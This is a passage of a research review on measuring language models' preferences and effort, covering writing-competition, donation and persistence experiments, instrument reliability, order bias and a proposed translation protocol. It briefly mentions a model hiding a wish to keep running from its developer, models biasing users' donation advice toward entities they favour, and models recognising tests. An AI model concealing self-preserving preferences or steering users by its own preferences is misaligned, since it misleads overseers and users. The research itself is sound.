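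Anthropic doesn't know whether the trend towards choosing these interventions comes from growing self-interest or from more attention to wellbeing in training. It advises readers to compare models and interventions with each other rather than rely on the absolute rates. It also warns that a model may hide some preferences from the company, such as a wish to keep running. No answer by itself changes a model's circumstances, but the answers may have some consequence, because Anthropic says it has begun to act on some of its models' preferences.

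The later cards also describe a test that varies how much work the model itself would have to do. Anthropic rewrote 50 tasks to make them easier or harder without changing their other features, then had models choose between these and a fixed set of other tasks. This avoids much of the problem with the earlier ranking, in which harder tasks were also more novel. The models' preference rose with difficulty up to a point and then fell. For Opus 4.8, it peaked earliest and fell fastest. Effort discounting predicts this fall, but a model might also avoid very hard tasks because it expects to fail at them.

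A model's stated preferences may also differ from its choices. Eleos AI Research, an outside organisation that assessed two early versions of Mythos Preview, found that the model's stated preferences among harmless tasks only weakly predicted which ones it would choose to carry out. The model tended to say it preferred complex and creative tasks, but when it had to perform one, it didn't choose them over simple and concrete ones.

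## Will a language model work harder for an outcome it prefers?

When a model accepts or refuses a stated trade-off, it shows its preference by naming an option. A rat can also show a preference by working harder for one reward than for another. A language model can do the same to some extent, since it can write a careful essay or a perfunctory one. An experimenter can therefore promise a good outcome for good work and see whether the essay improves. The model doesn't choose between outcomes during this test, so any effect of its preferences has to appear in the quality of its work.

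### Prizes for good writing

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested seven models this way, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first measured each model's preferences by having it choose between pairs of outcomes from one of four domains: animals, countries, religions and political policies. In the first three, each outcome was a number of lives saved, such as 60 giant pandas or 1,000 people of a particular religion.

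Zhou and Ackerman estimated a utility for each outcome from thousands of these choices. The larger the gap between two utilities, the more often the model should pick the outcome with the higher one. The utilities predicted 94 per cent of the choices held back from the fitting, and at least 89 per cent for every model in every domain. Saving more animals of one species almost always scored higher than saving fewer. Some rankings were less reassuring, such as GLM-5.1 giving its lowest score on the country list to saving one person from Norway. A bias like that would be dangerous if it affected how well a model did its job.

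The models then entered writing competitions. They wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, incident postmortems (reports on technical failures) and English translations of Chinese passages. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Each model wrote two entries on the same topic, one for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and one for an outcome in the bottom third.

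Three other language models compared the two entries without seeing the outcomes. They read each pair in both orders, and the majority decided. There were 75 pairs for every combination of model, task and domain, for a total of 8,400 comparisons.

The panel declared a tie in 54 per cent of the comparisons. In the rest, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6), which is no better than chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a significant advantage.

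### What did change the quality

This null result could mean that the models can't vary their writing, or that the judges can't detect the difference. Zhou and Ackerman therefore ran three more tests with the same tasks and judges. In the first, both prompts offered funding for a children's hospital, and one also urged the model to take the greatest possible care. In the second, one prompt called the model "world-class" and the other called it "skilled". In the third, one prompt said that winning would fund something plainly harmful, such as weapons aimed at particular ethnic groups, and the other mentioned no outcome. The table gives the percentage of decided comparisons won by the entry named first.

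| Comparison | All tasks | Essays | Grant abstracts | Postmortems | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred | 51.2 | 50.2 | 53.8 | 52.7 | 47.9 |
| Urged to take care against not urged | 76.8 | 84.0 | 80.6 | 80.7 | 61.8 |
| "World-class" against "skilled" | 61.2 | 74.4 | 60.8 | 55.1 | 54.4 |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5 | 40.8 | 29.9 | 46.9 | 44.4 |

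Urging worked in 25 of the 28 combinations. It made postmortems about 66 words longer and essays 17 words longer. A separate model that wasn't told which essays were written with urging also rated their arguments as deeper. Essays grew by a third of a word on average when a preferred outcome was at stake.

The confidence interval for preferred outcomes extends to 3.6 points above chance, while urging moved the win rate by 26.8 points. So any average effect of preferred outcomes on these tasks is probably less than a seventh of the effect of urging. The one faint sign of an effect was that grant abstracts for preferred outcomes were 4.7 words longer, compared with 14.4 for urging, but the 4.7-word difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of features tested.

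### Were the prizes too similar?

The win rate did not reliably rise with the utility gap between the two outcomes (slope 0.0040, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.0123 to 0.0203). It should have risen if the preferences were merely too weak to affect the writing. Promising to save 1,000 people also produced no better writing than a competition with nothing at stake.

However, the slope is weaker evidence than the overall win rate. A second analysis, which allowed for differences between models, tasks and domains, estimated that the win rate rose by 0.7 percentage points per unit of utility, with an interval from −1.8 to 3.2. The utility gaps ranged from 0.31 to 4.23 units, so at the top of that interval the win rate would rise by more than 12 points between the smallest gap and the largest.

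The tenth of the pairs with the largest gaps had the highest win rate, 57.3 per cent. The experimenters attribute this to the policy domain, where models seemed to write worse for policies they ranked low, such as a total ban on abortion. The models wrote no better for policies they ranked high than for an unspecified outcome.

This exception makes the null result easier to understand. Only the policy list included outcomes a model might prefer to prevent. In the other three domains, even the lowest-ranked outcome was good, because it saved somebody or something. A low utility there means only that the model prefers other outcomes, so it may have no reason to write worse for a low-ranked one, such as saving a jellyfish.

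The models would presumably also rank the harmful outcomes low, but Zhou and Ackerman chose these outcomes independently and didn't include them in any model's ranking. Poor writing for a harmful cause may therefore reflect the model's preferences. It may also be a weak form of refusal left over from safety training, which the filters for outright refusals didn't catch. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but placing the harmful outcomes on the same utility scale as the others would help.

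### Objections and replies

Developers train models to write well whatever the topic, so quality may already be as high as it can go. The experimenters reply that there was evidently room for better writing, because urging easily beat the ordinary prompt, while preferred outcomes did not (48.6 per cent, 45.7 to 51.4). But urging also changes what the model has been asked to do. A model that always does the job as specified would write better when asked to, but a preferred outcome would not improve its writing, so it would write equally well for elephants and cockroaches.

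The experimenters' search for tasks is consistent with this. Strongly urging a model to do well didn't improve its scores on standard tests of mathematics, science and coding, apparently because it does its best on them anyway. The experimenters chose writing tasks because urging made a difference there.

Another objection is that the models may not have believed in the sponsor. The experimenters answer that harmful outcomes did change the writing, although they appeared in the same kind of prompt. But a model could react to a mention of bioweapons without believing that anyone would build them. Better evidence comes from a test in which the models reasoned before writing essays. That test also gave a null result, and the models' reasoning showed belief in the scenario much more often than suspicion.

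Nobody ran the same competition with people. The experimenters agree that human data would be useful, but say that collecting it was beyond the project's scope and budget and that their point holds without it. It does hold as a description of these seven models, but it is harder to say that the models lack something people have, because we don't know how much better a person would write to save 60 elephants instead of one cockroach. Many people might write the best essay they could in either case.

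Rats may not show their preferences in such a test either. Even Cousins's dopamine-depleted rats climbed when the other arm of the maze was empty. An animal with no alternative can work equally readily for rewards it would rank very differently if offered both. The writing competition resembles the maze with an empty arm because a model that writes a worse essay saves nothing it could use elsewhere.

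### Do preferences affect other behaviour?

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices between outcomes are not evidence that the preferred outcomes motivate a model or affect its behaviour in other contexts. They add that seemingly misaligned preferences are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. The claim about motivation follows from their data for writing quality, but the claim about other contexts is too broad.

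*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) compared five leading models' preferences among entities with what the models did for simulated users. Without being told to act on their preferences, all five gave donation advice that matched those preferences and refused more often to recommend donations to entities they liked less.

Performance on the tasks themselves again varied little with the models' preferences. On yes-or-no reading questions, two models were slightly more accurate when a preferred entity was involved, one was slightly less accurate and two showed no relationship. Slama and colleagues found no effect on complex, multi-step tasks. Preferences thus seem to affect what a model recommends more than how well it works. The effect on recommendations could still matter a good deal to someone who asks where to donate.

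Persistence may be a more sensitive measure than quality. In an experiment from *Value Leakage* (2026), models had to send bitcoin to a recipient with a tool that always returned an error. The experimenters counted each model's attempts before it gave up, leaving out refusals. Every model made more attempts for some recipients than for others, and the number of attempts correlated with how much the models said they liked a donation to each recipient.

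The number of attempts comes closer to measuring effort discounting than the essays do because each further attempt is optional, though it resembles a break point more than an indifference point. A model may also give up early because a recipient seems slightly suspicious. Another reason for caution is that when GPT-5.5 picked its own recipient, it presumably chose one it liked, yet that condition ranked only ninth of 15 for persistence.

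### When the task varies instead of the outcome

*Motivation in Large Language Models*, from March 2026, seems to conclude the opposite, that models behave as if they have motivation. Five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, rated from 1 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of 1,305 tasks. In separate conversations, the experimenters told each model to choose one of two tasks and do it. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task about 12 points higher than the other on average.

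The motivation ratings also correlated with some measures of effort. GPT-4o read the finished answers and scored how much effort they showed. These scores correlated with reported motivation at 0.31 to 0.44, depending on how and when the experimenters asked for the motivation rating. Answer length in tokens correlated more weakly with reported motivation, at 0.18 to 0.30.

However, the models never had to do the tasks they chose, because the experimenters stopped each response once the model had named a task. A model might choose differently if it had to finish the task, as Eleos found with early versions of Mythos Preview.

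The large differences between the tasks are another likely cause of the correlations with effort. The tasks included physical jobs that no language model can do, requests that a model should refuse, and counting from one to a billion. A model can rate such a task low and then produce a short, poor answer without reducing its effort. The type of task alone explained 68 per cent of the variation in ratings. Zhou and Ackerman avoid this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the outcome.

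The motivation study also included a test of that kind, in which the experimenters put a sentence before each task, such as a promise of $1,000 for success or a statement that trying hard was pointless. The table gives averages over the five models, with effort and performance scored out of 7.

| Added sentence | Reported motivation | How often models chose the task | Judged effort | Judged performance | Tokens |
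|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2 | 50% | 5.56 | 5.41 | 541 |
| $1,000 for success | 82.4 | 81% | 5.42 | 5.22 | 523 |
| Loss of money for failure | 91.3 | not tested | 5.43 | 5.18 | 569 |
| Trying hard is pointless | 68.1 | 12.5% | 5.38 | 5.16 | 465 |
| The task is meaningless | 55.5 | not tested | 5.08 | 5.00 | 381 |

In a study that appeared to contradict Zhou and Ackerman, models chose the task with $1,000 attached four times out of five, but did slightly worse work when offered the money than when offered nothing. Both this study and Zhou and Ackerman's find that when the task stays the same and only the outcome varies, an incentive can sway a model's choice without improving its work.

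Some differences between models don't show up in the averages. Gemini wrote 830 tokens instead of 761 when promised $1,000, and its judged effort rose slightly, though its performance fell. Across all five models, none of the ten sentences tested significantly raised average effort, and several lowered it sharply. The drops are hard to interpret as lost motivation, because telling a model that hard work is pointless is close to instructing it not to work hard.

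### Are length and quality good measures of effort?

The threat of losing money produced the longest answers in the table but worse performance than no threat at all. An experimenter who measured effort by counting tokens would therefore report an increase, despite the worse performance.

Length is a useful measure of effort because it reflects work the model has actually done, and anyone can count it. But it misses the work of making a text shorter, and the visible answer may leave out a long stretch of reasoning. Models also write at length by default.

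Quality depends on ability as well as effort, so a model that tries harder at something it can't do will score no better. Judges may also confuse effort and quality. GPT-4o's effort scores correlated at 0.81 with its own quality scores, which suggests that it largely gave the same mark twice. In the writing competitions, the judges tended to favour longer essays, abstracts and postmortems. Translation leaves less freedom over length, which may partly explain why urging helped least there. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the separate ratings of argument and fluency also improved even after Zhou and Ackerman adjusted for word count.

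### Fifty cents for a correct answer

Economists have a more objective way to measure effort. In a real-effort task, people do something tedious, such as counting the zeros in a table, and earn money for each correct answer. If higher pay makes them give more correct answers, the economist infers that they tried harder.

In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave eight of these tasks to 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, mainly to find out whether online participants could use such models to cheat. Each model attempted each task 20 times under each of five prompts. The basic prompt asked for accurate answers. The other four either promised $0.50 per correct answer or said there would be no payment, and two of these four also told the model that it was a human participant.

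Average accuracy was between 68.1 and 68.6 per cent under all five prompts. Without the human role, promised money was associated with a rise of half a percentage point, and with it there was no difference. Each prompt had 3,680 attempts, so the experiment could have missed an average gain of one point but probably not one of five. (Some of the published p-values are greater than 1, which is impossible, but the percentages leave little doubt.)

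A language model's architecture fixes roughly how much computation goes into each token, but the model can write more or fewer tokens. In the motivation study, adding a single sentence changed the number considerably. Belotti and colleagues infer that language models have "no effort margin to adjust", arguing that the architecture fixes the computation for each query and so the models always exert maximum effort. This inference goes beyond the data, because they recorded token use but compared only accuracy across the prompts.

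Accuracy was also a poor measure of extra effort. The models solved every addition problem and 98 per cent of the number-pair problems without any incentive, which left little room for improvement. They solved only 25 per cent of the 6 × 6 sudokus, but they may have been limited by ability or by the cap of 2,048 tokens per answer. Unlike the writing competitions, the experiment didn't include urging, so it doesn't show that anything in a prompt could have raised accuracy. The models also had no use for the fifty-cent incentive.

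### Making the work optional

None of these experiments offers a choice between a high-effort option and a low-effort one, so none can give an indifference point. An experiment that does could reuse most of the writing competition's design. For example, a model could choose between translating ten passages, after which a sponsor would save 60 elephants, and translating one passage, after which the sponsor would save ten. The prompt has to make clear that either choice is acceptable, because a model that interprets the prompt as requiring all the work will do it whatever the reward. The model must then actually translate the passages it has chosen.

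The experimenter would lower the larger reward from 60 elephants in steps of five, starting a fresh conversation for each offer and repeating each offer many times. If the model usually translated ten passages for 25 elephants but only one when the offer fell to 20, the nine extra passages would offset the value of 10 to 15 extra elephants. This is Bardgett's devaluation step with translations in place of the barrier. Repeating it with four passages, and then with seven, would begin to trace a discount function.

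The controls from the maze also apply here. When both options require translating one passage, the model should choose more elephants, and it should do the same when both require ten. The experimenter would also keep any reasoning-effort setting fixed and count the tokens, to check that ten passages take more work than one and that the model doesn't save effort by translating carelessly.

A model might still translate all ten passages for 11 elephants, or even for ten. That would show no aversion to the work, perhaps because the model loses nothing by writing more tokens. The experimenter could instead give the model a fixed number of tokens, say 10,000, to divide between two documents, each tied to a different outcome. This would measure how the model trades one outcome against the other when its work is limited, rather than how much it dislikes work.

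## How much of the result comes from the measuring procedure?

An experimenter can ask a language model in several ways what reward would make up for translating ten passages. The model could choose between a large job and a small one, name the lowest reward it would accept for the large one, or predict which job it would choose. If the model has a settled preference, its answers should agree. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, checked whether such answers agree when the questions are about the model's own circumstances.

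### Five ways of asking

Earlier researchers had used different questions, models and outcomes, so nobody could tell why their results conflicted. Hung kept the models and outcomes fixed and varied only the question format. The 15 outcomes included shutdown, losing memory between conversations, human oversight and repetitive work. Hung asked eight models about every outcome in five formats, with five repetitions, and collected 11,400 responses.

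In one instrument, the model chooses between two described situations, and in another it predicts such a choice. Two more use a points game like the one from Keeling and colleagues; one grades intensity in numbers and the other in words. In the fifth, the model directly states an exchange rate between two outcomes.

For each instrument, Hung averaged the rankings of the 15 outcomes over all the models, then compared the averages. Choices and predicted choices gave almost the same ranking (a correlation of 0.99), and the two points games also agreed well (0.86). But the ranking from choices was unrelated to the ranking from the numerical points game (0.01) and had a weak negative correlation with the ranking from the verbal game (−0.29). Hung had to write new wording for the pleasant end of the verbal scale and may have reversed its direction, which could explain the negative correlation but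 not the correlation of 0.01.

Hung also divided the variation in the scores into parts. Differences between the models' rankings that held across instruments had a variance of 0.0279. Differences between the models that changed with the instrument had a variance of 0.1963. The share that depends on the instrument is therefore

0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279) ≈ 0.876.

In 200 simulated datasets with no instrument effect, this share averaged 0.278 and never exceeded 0.442. In the real data, it stayed between 0.777 and 0.934 when Hung left out any one instrument, any one model, or four outcomes that the verbal scale couldn't grade properly. Hung concludes that a preference measured with one instrument reflects both the model and the instrument, and that researchers should repeat a finding with other instruments before anyone acts on it.

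The 87.6 per cent covers only the differences between models. The five models in this analysis had similar average rankings (correlations of 0.62 to 0.95), so there was little difference for an instrument to detect, and the figure could be high even if all the models shared a stable preference. However, the shared ranking wasn't very stable either. The same arithmetic on Hung's other published variances, 0.3124 and 0.1883, suggests that about 62 per cent of the variance in the shared ranking depended on the instrument.

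Asking the same question more often doesn't solve the problem. With n instruments and r repetitions, the reliability of a model's ranking is

0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/n + 0.3279/(n × r)).

This gives 0.348 for Hung's five instruments and five repetitions. Doubling the repetitions raises it to 0.378, while doubling the instruments instead raises it to 0.516. With a single instrument, even unlimited repetitions can't raise it above 0.12. Reaching 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individual cases, would take about 38 instruments.

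Reliability varied widely across the 15 outcomes. It was 0.89 for human oversight and 0.46 for repetitive work, the outcome closest to effort. It was zero for four outcomes, including the deletion of a model's weights.

Hung worked alone in a short research sprint, and the study has some large gaps. The main analysis leaves out three of the eight models because too many of their scores were missing or unusable. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18 per cent of the questions, and every exchange rate it did give was exactly zero. Hung also planned a task in which one option carried a cost or a reward, but never built it. The study therefore gives good reason to distrust an exchange rate from a single type of question, but it doesn't show how much a measured cost of work would vary.

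### Letting the model decline to choose

Most of these experiments force a model to pick an option. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when 24 models can also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". It ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, for each model twice, once from the model's comparisons of the values in the abstract and once from its choices about what to do in 3,000 described dilemmas.

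When the models had to pick a side in both tasks, the correlation between the two rankings varied widely from model to model. Allowing neutral answers to the abstract questions raised it markedly, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. But allowing them in the dilemmas as well lowered it to around zero or below for many models.

The models were the same throughout, but the correlation changed because Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings. Each model gave neutral answers to between 48 and 100 per cent of the abstract comparisons. Removing weak preferences from one ranking made it more consistent with the other, but removing them from both left too few choices to rank the values reliably.

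This matters for effort discounting because a model should give a neutral answer at its indifference point. Suppose a model gets the same offer 100 times, accepts it 30 times, refuses it 30 times and calls the options equal 40 times. If the experimenter drops the neutral answers, the model accepts half the time and seems indifferent. If the experimenter counts them as refusals, it accepts 30 per cent of the time, and the estimated indifference point moves to a higher reward. Keeling and colleagues faced a similar problem when they counted a refusal to play as a choice to give up points. It seems best to record neutral answers and refusals separately, and to report the indifference point with and without them.

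### Choosing between identical options

The order of the options shouldn't matter either. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios and answer with a single letter. Some questions offered the same portfolio as both A and B, so a model with no bias should have chosen each letter half the time.

Most models strongly favoured one letter. The experimenters scored each model from 0, for always choosing the same letter, to 1, for choosing both equally often. GPT-4o scored 0.009 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored 0.000, while Llama 3.1 8B had the highest score of the unmodified models, 0.836. The bias also depended on wording. Gemma 2 scored 0.80 with the standard question and 0.17 when a few words changed, such as "select" in place of "choose".

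Adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the other two also changed how strongly the models preferred one of the original two over the other. Scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.92 on a similar scale, where 1 means no change. A score of 0.12 means the odds of choosing one original portfolio over the other changed by a factor of about 15.

All 12 models still consistently favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both counts, so they weren't choosing at random. Buchanan and Foster point out that favouring a letter does no economic harm when the two portfolios are identical. But an experimenter looking for an indifference point deliberately makes the options nearly equal in value, so a small bias can determine the result.

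The experimenters correct for order bias by asking every question twice, with the options swapped. Suppose a model takes the costly option 80 per cent of the time when it comes first and 35 per cent when it comes second. The log-odds, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of acceptances to refusals, are about 1.4 and −0.6. Their average is 0.4, which corresponds to choosing the costly option about 60 per cent of the time. Every offer needs its own swap because the size of the bias differed between pairs of portfolios, and for one model even the average direction of the bias depended on the set of pairs used.

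### How noise can look like effort discounting

Choice noise causes a less obvious error when offers only fall and the first refusal ends the test, as in Bardgett's task. The following example is a calculation made for this report, not a published result.

Two agents are both indifferent when the costly option pays 5 units. As in the logistic curves described earlier, the probability that either accepts an offer of A units is

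1 / (1 + exp(−b(A − 5))).

The constant b measures how consistently an agent chooses. The first agent has b = 5, so it accepts an offer of 6 units more than 99 per cent of the time and an offer of 4 units less than 1 per cent of the time. The second has b = 0.5, so it accepts 6 units 62 per cent of the time and 4 units 38 per cent of the time. The experimenter starts at 8 units and lowers the offer by one after each acceptance.

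To find the average first refusal, we weight each offer by the chance of reaching it multiplied by the chance of refusing it once reached. The second agent's first refusal comes at 8 units 18 per cent of the time, at 7 units 22 per cent of the time (0.82 × 0.27), and so on down.

| | Consistent agent (b = 5) | Noisy agent (b = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| True indifference point | 5 | 5 |
| Average first refusal, offers falling from 8 | 4.5 | 5.9 |
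| Average first refusal, offers falling from 12 | 4.5 | 6.9 |
| Average first acceptance, offers rising from 2 | 5.5 | 4.1 |

If the estimate is halfway between the last accepted offer and the first refused one, it is 5.0 for the consistent agent, which is correct, and 6.4 for the noisy agent. Since the low-effort option offers 2 units, the work seems to reduce the reward's value by 3 units for the first agent and 4.4 for the second, although the true reduction is 3 for both. A drug that made rats choose more erratically could therefore seem to make them more averse to the climb.

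The noisy agent has several chances to refuse a good offer, and starting at 12 gives it more, which makes the error worse. Repeating the whole test many times doesn't correct the error, because the average only gets closer to 5.9.

Rising offers produce the opposite error. In this example, averaging the falling and rising series gives 5 for both agents, but only because the two series start equally far from the indifference point, which an experimenter wouldn't know in advance.

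Position bias also has a larger effect on a noisy agent. If being listed first adds 1 to the log-odds of choosing an option, the apparent indifference point moves by 1/b, which is 0.2 units for the consistent agent and 2 units for the noisy one.

### Separating preferences from errors

A better procedure is to make every offer many times, in mixed order, and to continue after refusals. The experimenter then fits the curve above to all the answers to estimate both the indifference point and b. If each offer from 2 to 8 units is made 50 times, the estimated indifference points for both agents should centre on 5 units, with standard errors of about 0.06 units for the consistent agent and 0.24 for the noisy one (also calculated for this report).

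The experimenter has to vary the offers, because the acceptance rate at a single offer can fit more than one indifference point. Suppose an agent accepts an offer of 6 units 62 per cent of the time. It could be a noisy agent that is indifferent at 5 units, or a less noisy one (b = 5) that is indifferent at 5.9. Testing a second offer would distinguish the two. Offers near the indifference point are the most useful, as Buchanan and Foster note, because an offer that an agent nearly always accepts gives little information about where it would switch.

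They estimated each model's aversion to risk separately from its consistency, which they measured with a scale that plays the same role as b. Gemma 4's scale was almost 40 times that of Llama 3.1 8B, but Llama was only about twice as averse to risk as Gemma. If a test stopped at the first refusal, its result could mix consistency with aversion to risk.

An experimenter can also change b without changing the model's preferences by adjusting temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses each token. Doubling the temperature halves b in a single-token choice. At a temperature of zero, this source of randomness disappears, but order and wording still affect the choice. Repeating an identical question then adds almost no information, so the experimenter would have to vary the wording or the order.

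Some models also make occasional choices that have nothing to do with the offer. If the consistent agent answered at random on one trial in ten, its average first refusal would rise from 4.5 to 4.8. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, include such lapses in their estimates. For a choice between two options, with ε as the share of random choices and m as the indifference point, their rule amounts to

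P(accept) = (1 − ε) / (1 + exp(−b(A − m))) + ε/2.

With ε at 0.1, the curve levels off at 95 per cent acceptance for very good offers and at 5 per cent for very bad ones. Without ε, a few odd refusals of excellent offers could make the fitted curve too shallow.

Abels and colleagues estimated these errors together with preferences in three games about sharing and protecting resources. Their full model also allows for discounting of later rewards, short-sighted planning and a tendency to repeat the previous action, which resembles the perseveration of a rat that keeps climbing. Three language models played 500 scenarios of each game. To measure noise, the experimenters repeated 100 of these scenarios ten times, each time in a fresh conversation.

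Estimating preferences and errors together predicted new choices better than assuming that the models planned perfectly, but the estimated preferences still differed between tests. In established questionnaires about sharing money, all three models gave about equal weight to their own and their partner's payoff, whereas in the games they gave almost no weight to the partner's. Abels and colleagues allowed for random errors in both cases, so these errors probably don't fully explain the difference. Estimates from one game did help predict choices in the others.

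This approach still depends on which errors the experimenter allows for. A low contribution in one of the games might come from indifference to the partner, short-sighted planning or heavy discounting of later benefits, and the experimenter can't always tell which from the data. In an effort task, a model that expects to fail at long jobs could look like one that dislikes work unless the experimenter measures its success rate separately.

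### A protocol for a language model

This protocol is an illustration and has not been run. It extends the optional translation task described earlier. The low-effort option is to translate one short passage, and the high-effort option is to translate 2, 4, 7 or 10. For each completed job, the experimenters make a real donation to a charity, 10 cents for the low-effort option and a varying sum for the high-effort one. The prompt gives the work and the donation for each option. As before, the model can choose either option but must do the work it chooses.

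The experimenter first finds the approximate switch point at each level of work by offering 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 cents ten times each in mixed order. The 5- and 10-cent offers help detect a model that prefers more work. The experimenter then chooses seven sums around each switch point and offers each one 40 times. This is still titration, but the offers change only between batches, so a single odd answer can't end the test or greatly change the later offers. If the model accepts or refuses every offer, the experimenter extends the range.

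Repeating all the tests with a reward of 20 cents for the low-effort option would help show whether work subtracts a fixed amount from the reward's value or reduces it by a proportion. The main test would then need 4 × 7 × 40 × 2 = 2,240 choices. If the model took the high-effort option half the time, it would translate about 7,600 passages.

Most of the controls have close equivalents in the rat experiments.

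| Step for the language model | What it checks | Rat control |
|---|---|---|
| Offer a larger and a smaller donation, each for one passage | Does the model prefer the larger donation? | No barrier in either arm |
| Offer the same two donations, each for ten passages | Does it still prefer the larger one when both jobs are long? | A barrier in both arms |
| Offer a donation for ten passages, or none for one passage | Will it do the long job at all? | Food behind the barrier and nothing in the other arm |
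| Swap the order and the labels of the options | Does it favour a position or a letter? | The larger reward on the right for some rats and on the left for others |
| Repeat one offer throughout the test | How often does its choice change when the offer doesn't? | Sessions in which the barrier arm always held eight pellets |
| Make both donations at the same time | Could it be avoiding a later donation? | A delay added to the easier option |
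| Ask what each option requires and pays | Did it understand the offer? | Forced trips into both arms |
| Use a fresh conversation for every choice | Do earlier offers affect later ones? | Rest days between drug sessions, though a rat still remembers |

The first control, which offers the model a larger and a smaller donation for equal work, matters most. If the model doesn't reliably choose the larger donation, the donation isn't working as a reward, and the amounts the model accepts for longer jobs can't be used to measure effort discounting.

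The experimenter should ask the comprehension questions in separate conversations that use the same prompt, because asking them just before a choice would draw the model's attention to the work and might change its choice. The experimenter should also count the finished passages, since a model that chooses to translate ten and translates only six has done less work than it chose to do.

Hung's results are a reason to add at least one different measuring procedure. The experimenter could ask the model to name the smallest donation for which it would translate ten passages, then compare that figure with the indifference point from its choices. If the two differ greatly, the experimenter should report both.

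### Problems that rats don't have

Unlike a rat, a language model may recognise an effort-discounting experiment from descriptions in its training text, then answer as it predicts a rat, a person or a well-behaved assistant would. Presenting the choice as part of an ordinary translation job would make recognition less likely. The experimenter could also tell the model in some conversations that it is being tested, and see whether the indifference point moves. Reading the model's written reasoning isn't enough to rule out recognition, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

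Instructions can also affect a model's choices. Even if the prompt allows either option, a model may treat the long job as an order, or choose the short one because it has learned that users like quick answers. To check for this, the experimenter could compare a prompt that mentions the user's time with one that doesn't, and test several wordings and languages. Experiments with rats don't need verbal instructions, though details of the apparatus can also affect the rats' choices.

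A model may decline to answer, much as two of Denk's rats wouldn't run after they were given haloperidol. But a model can also reply that the two options are equally good or that its choice depends on something the experimenter left out, which a rat can't do.

Running 2,240 separate conversations with one model is closer to running 2,240 trials with one rat than to running one trial with each of 2,240 rats. An experimenter can use these conversations to measure that model's indifference point precisely, but can learn little from them about how much other models would differ. To study language models in general, the experimenter would have to repeat the protocol on many of them and record the exact versions.
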